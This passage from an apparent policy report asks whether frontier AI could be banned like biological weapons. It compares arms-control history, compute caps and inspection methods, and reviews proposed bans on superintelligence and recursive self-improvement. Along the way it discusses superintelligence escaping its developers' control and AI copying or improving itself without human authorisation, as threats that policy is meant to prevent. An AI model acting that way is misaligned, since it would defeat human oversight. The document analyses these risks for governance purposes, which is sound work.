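### "AI is not a weapon"

Lewis, writing for CEPA, objects to the comparison because "AI is not a weapon." It can improve existing weapons and may help create new ones, but governments could deal with that by amending existing agreements. He thinks blanket bans appeal to commentators and Congress because they remove the need to identify specific risks. As a warning, he recalls that people involved in early efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, whose equipment can also grow germs.

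This is a good objection to treating all AI as the treaty treats an anthrax bomb. It is less effective against Browne and Miotti, who mainly fear that the makers of a superintelligence will lose control of it while meaning no harm, not that somebody will aim it at an enemy. They think calling AI a weapon understates the danger, because a weapon does nothing until somebody uses it. But this difference also makes the biological ban harder to copy. The BWC prohibits germs intended for hostile purposes, and a company building superintelligence would say, probably sincerely, that its purposes were peaceful.

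Ball's main objection to a ban on superintelligence was that nobody could write one. He asked Tegmark to imagine a system that had solved the great open problems of mathematics and sped up many sciences, and that could write code and reason about law better than any person. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous, but the ban might well prohibit it.

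Ball also argued that a ban would create a monopoly. He said scientists can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least parts of it, so governments would have to authorise some group to do that, and that group might become a global cartel. He also used the inevitability argument, saying the United States would lose a lot by slowing down "when others are not doing that", but he said this was not the point he wanted to pursue.

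Tegmark replied that a law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It could list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that a new system would not cause them. He compared this to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, and cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he said had maimed over 100,000 American babies. The true history supports his argument better. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it.

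The BWC's general purpose criterion, which doesn't list germs, is some evidence that a government can ban something without describing every form it might take. But it doesn't address Ball's worry that people whose jobs or businesses AI threatened would use a general AI regulator to block harmless and useful systems. Diplomats in 1972 had little reason to worry about that, because few voters or businesses had a stake in whether a laboratory made weapons.

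Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill a large part of humanity below 1%, perhaps at 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments went on without any safety standards. Ball therefore compares AI to computers and software, which governments have regulated mostly after something went wrong, and Tegmark compares it to a lethal bird flu that somebody is trying to make airborne. The history of biological weapons can't show which of them is right. It is useful mainly to people who already think the danger is very large and want to know whether restraint is possible.

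The comparison also helps answer Kurzweil's warning about economic suicide. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argued that the ban was good for biotechnology. The public first met nuclear technology as a bomb, she wrote, and never fully trusted nuclear power, while biologists gave up weapons and went on to build an industry that produced Covid-19 vaccines at record speed. She gives the treaty too much credit, because it contains no rules on laboratory safety. Scientists and national regulators created those. But biotechnology did not collapse after governments banned one use of it.

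### Did AI researchers refuse to build weapons?

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers released an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* said that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. It said that most AI researchers likewise don't wish to make weapons, and fear that the public will turn against their whole field if others make them. By the following January, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against such weapons.

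The signatories wanted to ban offensive weapons that select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control". This would cover armed quadcopters that could search for and kill people matching a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. The letter predicted that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords, because they need no rare materials. It called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. The signatories used this claim of inevitability to argue for acting early, whereas AI companies usually use such claims to justify building the technology.

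Their history gave too much credit to scientists' refusal to work on weapons. Most biologists have never done such work, but a weapons programme needs only a small share of them. Fort Detrick recruited enough, and the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. The chemist Fritz Haber directed Germany's first chlorine attack at Ypres and received a Nobel Prize after the war. Scientists such as Meselson did help to bring about the bans, but by persuading governments, not by depriving laboratories of staff.

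The hope that AI researchers would keep out of weapons work has mostly failed. It looked reasonable in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from American military drones. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses a year earlier, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target through the last part of an attack after losing contact with the pilot. More than a decade of talks at the United Nations has not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons.

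Some resistance to military uses of AI survives. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic objected to the weapons on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough, so it did not rule them out permanently. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, though it said the agreement contained similar limits. A company that refuses military work can therefore expect a competitor to be ready to take its place, as George's colleague was.

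Even if the letter had fully succeeded, it would not have settled the question about frontier AI, because it opposed only one use of the technology and praised the rest. Elon Musk could endorse it and help found OpenAI in the same year without contradicting himself.

### How far does one case generalise?

Campaigners often add other examples of restraint, and the opinion piece in The Guardian begins with the genetic engineers of the 1970s. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. They worried, for example, about giving common bacteria genes from tumour-causing viruses. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could resume, with stricter precautions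 for riskier work. The National Institutes of Health issued rules the next year and later relaxed them.

The pause lasted only about seven months and was meant to let the work continue safely. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short moratorium while scientists work out safety rules, but a poor one for giving up a technology. The scientists also had little reason to fear that a rival who ignored the pause would dominate them.

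Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But most attempts to clone an animal fail, and a country would gain no wealth or military power from a cloned child, so countries have had little reason to try.

The Guardian piece also mentions a scientist who went to prison for genetically engineering people. He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years. The punishment may have deterred others, but the girls had already been born. A ban that works this way is useful when society can live with one violation, but it would not be enough for a technology that could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody built it.

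The newest example is mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged that nobody create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Scientists can rarely act this early. Nobody will be able to make such bacteria for perhaps a decade or more, so the restraint has hardly been tested. Researchers have given up very little so far, and no rival is close to succeeding.

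A longer list would not necessarily be better evidence, because people compile these lists by looking for technologies that societies restrained. Suppose societies restrain only one tempting technology in 20. Somebody who searched through 200 would still find about ten successes, enough for a persuasive article, and might never mention the 190 failures. Barnett and colleagues, who think technology is close to inevitable, select in the opposite direction by choosing examples of failed restraint. To learn how often restraint works, a historian would have to start with the technologies that experts in some past year considered feasible, valuable and dangerous, and then trace what happened to all of them.

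Even then, the historian might miscount. Scientists who quietly drop a dangerous idea leave few records, so the lists miss some successes. Governments also hide violations. A 1985 list of technologies the great powers had given up could have included biological weapons, while Biopreparat was employing thousands of people to make them.

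## Does AI have the features that made those bans possible?

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) list 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and examine what happened when governments tried to limit them. Their results are a fairer guide to AI's chances than a list of famous bans, because they didn't start from the successes. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about AI, and they regard the biological weapons treaty as a strange model to copy.

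### Why arms control is rare

States could save a great deal by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let its rival's inspectors in. But an inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the state that allows it.

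In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The first state can spend *k* on a secret programme that has a chance λ of producing the weapon in a given period. Having the weapon would be worth *G* more to it than the punishment it would face if the other state caught it. *S* is the most the watching state can offer in return for honesty. That state detects an unfinished programme with probability τ, and everyone learns of a finished weapon. If we ignore the discount for delay, the first state keeps its promise when

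[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period. The watching state must be able to detect cheating at least 44% of the time if *G* is 60, and at least 78% of the time if *G* is 90. A weapon that a state could build faster would also require closer monitoring.

But monitoring can also reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. If it takes that much monitoring to keep the states honest, no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always find an agreement, however tempting the weapon.

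Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he obstructed inspectors because he thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and in 2003 the United States invaded to end programmes that had already stopped. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit battleships because spies could watch the shipyards and no country had to admit inspectors.

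Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make this problem worse. They consider how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones, because the harder this is, the more closely they must look. They also consider how widely armies and businesses use the technology, because the more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets inspectors will come across.

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to agree on once outsiders could tell the missiles from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Missiles and space rockets stood on similar above-ground launch pads, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles in underground silos and launching spacecraft from well-known sites. American analysts could now distinguish the two, so the United States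 stopped asking for inspections, and the governments agreed on limits.

Arms control agreements are least likely when a technology's civilian and military versions look the same and it is also in use everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and include in it cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement they find there is the BWC, which they consider badly flawed because of its verification problems. Some campaigners cite the BWC as a precedent, but governments signed it without solving the verification problem that usually prevents such treaties.

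Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, help explain why governments signed it anyway. They argue that restraint has to be desirable and feasible. It is desirable when a weapon seems horrible and is not very useful. Most states have given up gas, but states with nuclear weapons have kept them because they are so effective, even though they are more horrible than gas. Restraint is feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it in practice and see whether others do, and few countries have to agree.

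Complete bans have also lasted better than rules with exceptions. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to allow submarines and bombers while forbidding attacks on certain targets, but they attacked those targets once they were at war.

Biological weapons were horrible, and soldiers hardly wanted them. The ban was simple, and it drew on a revulsion against poisoned weapons that goes back to ancient Hindu law. These features seem to have been enough for governments to sign without any way to check whether others complied.

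### Four technologies compared

The table applies these tests to the weapons that governments have tried to control and to frontier AI as it stands in late 2026.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | Doubtful | Moderate | Very high | High and rising |
| Commercial value | None for the weapons, large for biotechnology | None for the weapons, very large for the chemical industry | Mostly electricity | Very large, from the same models |
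| Danger to the user | High if the disease is contagious | Moderate, since wind can blow gas back | High, through retaliation | Disputed |
| Ease of hiding | Easy | Easy for small amounts, hard for stockpiles | Hard, because making the fuel takes large plants | Hard while training, easy once trained |
| Ease of definition | Fairly easy, by purpose | Fairly easy, by purpose and lists | Easy | Hard |
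| Number of capable actors | Many states and some groups | Many states and some groups | Nine states have them, and more could | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

Judgments of AI's military usefulness are partly forecasts. Scharre and Lamberth warn that armed forces see AI as "game-changing", and that this belief could prevent restraint even where it is exaggerated. The generals of 1969 did not see biological weapons this way. Restraint is slightly easier because superintelligence does not exist yet, so no officer's career depends on it. But armies already use less capable AI and can see that each generation is more useful than the last.

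Commercial value is the greatest obstacle to an agreement. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. No company lost a product when Nixon gave up anthrax bombs, but a limit on training larger models would stop AI companies from building the next version of their product.

The entry for hiding is split between training and use because training a frontier model takes a huge building full of chips, while the finished model is a file that somebody can copy. Inspectors can count missiles after a country has built them, but most of the checking for AI has to happen before or during training.

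AI is also hard to define. Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But they note that states did ban particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. Most proposals for AI therefore limit the amount of computation in a training run, which is at least a clear number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls this a pragmatic but indirect proxy for danger. The history of arms control gives a reason to worry about such proxies. Scharre and Lamberth find that early bans on new weapons do better when they address intent, as the ban on blinding lasers does, because technical details soon go out of date.

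The small number of capable actors is the feature of AI that most favors an agreement. Many US–Soviet treaties could work despite their complicated rules partly because only two governments had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier training today, though other countries that make chips would have to help.

AI is therefore almost the opposite of biological weapons as a subject for a treaty. Governments gave up biological weapons because their usefulness was doubtful, even though they were easy to hide. AI is very valuable, so states are less willing to give it up and more tempted to cheat, but at present its most dangerous forms need data centres that are hard to hide. An AI treaty would need inspections, which the BWC lacks, and for now they are probably feasible. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil,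 Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements, similarly concludes that AI's strategic value would make verification essential.

Vaynman and Volpe disagree, putting AI in the dead zone because they think efforts to control it face "insurmountable challenges". Their reasoning is about military AI, whose purpose an inspector could learn only by reading secret code. But a limit on all large training runs would apply to armies and companies alike, so inspectors would only have to check how much computation went into a model, not what it was for.

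That avoids much of the problem of telling uses apart, but inspections could still expose unrelated secrets, because a data centre holds the secrets of everyone who rents it. There is some reason for optimism in the history of the CWC. Chemicals are also used throughout the economy, and inspectors gained access because armies kept gas in a few specialised units and companies negotiated protection for their trade secrets.

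For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be useless against a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

### A weapon that nobody can aim

Tegmark claims that both sides lose the AI race if either finishes it. If he is right, that outweighs everything else in the table. Superintelligence would be a weapon that nobody could aim, so *G* in Coe and Vaynman's inequality would be negative, and no state would want to cheat even without monitoring.

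The history of weapons gives two reasons to doubt that danger to the user is enough to make governments give up a weapon. At Loos in September 1915, the British released chlorine, and in places the wind blew it back over their own trenches. After such accidents, armies kept using gas but put it in shells, which burst a safe distance away. The Soviet Union made weapons from plague and smallpox, although its scientists knew, as Nixon did, that an epidemic could spread out of control. Danger to the user stops a government only if its leaders think engineers cannot remove the danger, and AI companies employ many able people who are trying to remove it from AI.

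Governments also don't agree that the danger exists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists disagreement about risks among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, but Scharre and Lamberth note that governments did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until somebody used them. If the fears about superintelligence are right, a demonstration of the danger might come too late to help. The American president still talks about winning, and one warning in a Chinese party journal does not prove that the Chinese government sees things differently.

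So danger to the user could be enough to make two governments keep a ban, but only if both believed in the danger and each knew that the other did. Partial belief would still help. In the example above, a government that cut its estimate of *G* from 90 to 45 because it feared losing control would keep its promise if its rival could detect cheating at least 28% of the time, down from 78%. Persuading governments of the danger could therefore partly replace inspections, but relying on it would be risky because a new leader might not be persuaded.

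### How could anyone check?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide checking compliance with an AI agreement into three jobs: tracking new chips, making sure known chips aren't used for anything forbidden, and finding hidden chips. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction.

Tracking new chips looks the most manageable, because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could register each chip there and follow it to an approved data centre. If tracking failed, governments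 could halt production.

Inspectors at a known data centre would have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would place continuous checks on every large group of chips. Training a big model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group can answer a user's question. The treaty would therefore allow limits on the speed of the connections between chips, so that a data centre could still run today's ChatGPT but could not train its successor. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Training and use are getting harder to tell apart, because companies now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding it for success, which looks much like ordinary use.

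Inspectors could also check a company's own account of a training run, an idea in three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The company would save copies of the model at intervals and record the data it used. An inspector would then rerun a randomly chosen stretch of the training and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. This would take only a small part of the original computation. But chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers when a computation is repeated, so the inspector would have to allow small differences without allowing enough to conceal cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers taps on network cables, sensors outside the chips, and whistleblower programmes.

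Much of this is unproven. In mid-2025, "Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development" estimated that secure checks built into chips were at least two years away. Until they exist, governments would need people inside one another's data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could prevent violations at known sites, since in the worst case they could cut the power to the whole building. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the methods are technically possible, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems and the question of how the United States and China would check each other.

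Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would be especially severe in such a visit, because somebody with enough access to a data centre might copy the model and take it away, which an inspector cannot do with a missile. Designers of verification systems therefore prefer to measure power use and network traffic from outside.

The trade-off would also differ between China and the United States. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections harm a country less if its press is free and civilian firms run the sites. Inspections would therefore probably harm China's government more than America's, although American companies do military work too.

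Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of the plan. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. It had located the buildings that hold only 15% of the chips, but it had looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

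Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers too big for an ordinary building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000-chip detection limit rests on that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

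A government trying to hide its chips could do better too. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their employer wants such agreements to succeed, so the admission deserves some weight.

### How fast would a limit wear out?

The largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a company gets 40% of that speed and trains for 100 days, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips. Satellites should be able to find a data center holding that many.

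But researchers keep discovering ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose these discoveries cut the computation threefold each year. After *t* years, the capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/3ᵗ. It will take only 10²⁴ when 3ᵗ reaches 100, so

*t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The run would then need about 290 chips, which would fit in three shipping containers. Satellites would start to miss it much earlier, in about a year, when it would need fewer than 10,000 chips. Someone cheating could already avoid satellite detection by training more slowly, since 10,000 chips could finish today's run in about 290 days.

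The rate of improvement is very uncertain. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, cites the most recent range of estimates, from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The "International AI Safety Report 2026" gave a range of twofold to sixfold, from a 2024 study.

| Yearly cut in computation | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations | Time until a 100-day run needs fewer than 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
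| Twofold | 6.6 years | 18 months |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 12 months |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 7 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 3 months |

The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. The estimate tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach a given test score, and averages the results using weights that its author calls subjective. It measures how fast followers can match what others have already done, so it is the right measure for a cheat copying a forbidden model but a poor one for someone trying to go beyond it.

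Several other estimates are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares Epoch AI's finding that the necessary computation halves every eight months, Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of about threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last is inferred from the falling price of using models, not measured from training, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

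An agreement might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in how researchers designed and trained models, both of which help more in larger training runs. If that is still true, someone with a small hidden cluster would gain less than the table implies, and a limit on large runs would slow some of the progress that makes the limit less effective. Progress could instead speed up if AI did more of the research.

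Governments could keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less computation than before. Each reduction would extend the rules to more companies and buildings, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

Governments could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check researchers' compliance, some of which involve monitoring organisations instead of chips. This differs from nuclear inspection, which accounts for uranium and doesn't have to restrict physicists' ideas. "The Closing Window" warns that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

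### Is nuclear arms control a better model?

Many researchers think so. Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would share the benefits of AI among its members and restrict non-members' access to chips.

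Comparing AI to nuclear weapons has two clear advantages over comparing it to biological weapons. First, nuclear weapons are extremely useful, so any success in limiting them shows that states can restrain themselves even when they have a lot to lose. Second, both technologies depend on something scarce and physical, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI, which makes some limits easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman explain that a ban on making nuclear fuel, which takes a few large plants, is easier to check than a ban on turning the fuel into bombs, which could happen on any military base. Similarly, inspectors could monitor large training runs more easily than everything people might do with a finished model.

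Nuclear inspections have a mixed record, however. Iran worked on a secret nuclear programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA can only report a violation, and that punishment is up to the UN Security Council and individual governments. Iran accepted strict limits in a 2015 deal, and according to the IAEA it was keeping to them when the United States withdrew in 2018. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, because of Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

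The nuclear treaties also never banned the bomb for everyone. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five countries could keep their weapons and the other members agreed not to build any. Governments could similarly let a few countries continue developing AI under supervision, but that would not satisfy anyone who thinks a single superintelligence could kill everybody.

Uranium also differs from chips in ways that make it easier to control. Businesses of every kind rent AI chips, but most have no use for highly enriched uranium. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also doesn't fall threefold a year, and inspectors still use 25 kilograms as the quantity from which a country might make one. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because it is worth knowing which nuclear policies would fail for AI and why.

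The Baruch Plan of 1946 is one of those warnings. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, think Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Chinese leaders could see an American offer to freeze AI today in much the same way, since American laboratories have so much more compute than Chinese ones.

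According to the same account, the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 29,000 chips today will need only one in a little over nine years.

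## Which AI capabilities could be put off-limits, and where would the line run?

Besides a cap on computation, lawmakers and campaigners have proposed banning particular uses of AI, systems with particular abilities, and the use of AI to build its own successors. OpenAI's leaders have suggested capping models according to how well they predict text. These restrictions would apply to different people, and some would be much easier to define than others.

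### Banning a use

The European Union already prohibits some uses of AI. Article 5 of its AI Act banned eight practices when it took effect in February 2025, including building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. The article applies to anyone who sells or uses such a system in the EU, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act exempts military and national security uses.

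When a ban covers a particular use of AI, a regulator can recognise a breach by looking at what somebody did with the system. For example, an employer may not use face-reading software to find out which staff are angry, but a games company may use the same software, subject to other rules, to see whether players are enjoying themselves. Because the ban applies to the use and not the software, it restricts very little research or engineering, but it also does almost nothing to limit frontier AI. A developer can still train a model of any ability, and if the model escaped the developer's control, there might be no user to fine.

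The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. That deadline is about to pass without an agreement. The call gives examples of possible limits but leaves the treaty text to governments, which would have to bind their own companies and armies. Some of the limits would ban uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons or passing it off as a human. Others would ban kinds of system, such as AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.

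Rivals can most easily accept a limit that doesn't require them to give up anything they want. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision.

### Banning a capability

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both conditions. Des Browne wrote for RUSI that he had signed the statement along with more than 800 other prominent people.

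Under these conditions, the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe, perhaps because people wanted to keep their jobs. A criminal law would have to specify who judges whether scientists agree and which country's public must consent. The statement specifies neither, though a call for signatures doesn't need to.

Bills in the United States and Britain now seek to ban superintelligence, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition in the press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders,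 Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The change matters because many models already match people at a broad range of tasks.

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, any one of which would make a system illegal, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside their own company. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies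 could lose their authorisation to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Reason objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. The magazine is libertarian and dislikes most regulation, but it has good evidence, because the sponsors' own press release says today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. The ban would also apply to security firms, which use AI to break into their customers' systems to find weak points before criminals do. And "could lead to" is very loose wording for a serious crime, since almost any advance in AI could lead to superintelligence eventually. American courts strike down criminal laws that don't tell ordinary people what is illegal.

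The bill's temporary pause has a clearer trigger. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Until the department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model even if the model turned out to help people make nerve gas.

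Whatever wording Congress chose for the permanent ban, somebody would have to test models for the forbidden abilities. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often off target. The word "superintelligence" has also become less clear. In September, Donald Trump told the UN that American government documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An American official who uses the term may therefore mean any kind of AI, including simple systems such as spam filters.

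### Banning AI that builds AI

Casar has since suggested a narrower law. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" dealing only with RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans.

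Casar has not published the text of the ban. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. On a September press call, he had described it as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. AI companies could go on much as they do now under that definition, since people still direct the work. But the bill also has wording about greatly accelerating research, and by that standard the leading companies would probably already be breaking the law. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and takes part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

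A law could set a limit somewhere between those two definitions, perhaps by restricting the share of research that AI may lead. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people take as long as before over the rest. The whole job then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast:

- At 26%, it goes 1.35 times as fast.
- At 50%, it goes twice as fast.
- At 90%, it goes ten times as fast.

A limit of 50% might not prevent AI from more than doubling the speed of research. METR found roughly a doubling when Claude was leading only about a quarter of the work, so much of the gain probably comes from tasks that people lead with Claude's help. A company could also evade the limit by putting a person nominally in charge of every project. To catch that, a regulator would have to read the company's internal records and judge who had really done the work.

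A broad ban on using AI to speed up AI research would also affect people far from the frontier. Engineers have used software for years to search for better training settings, and students ask chatbots to fix the code that trains their small models.

Regulating one step in the process might be easier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, has suggested that companies wait for a period before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. An auditor could check when a company started using a model much more easily than what share of the research the model had led. The wait would slow the cycle without stopping it, and give people time to test each model before it helped build the next.

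### Capping the size of training runs

The clearest line is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty MIRI published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty would bind everyone in its member states. The United States and China would lead the coalition and press other countries to join.

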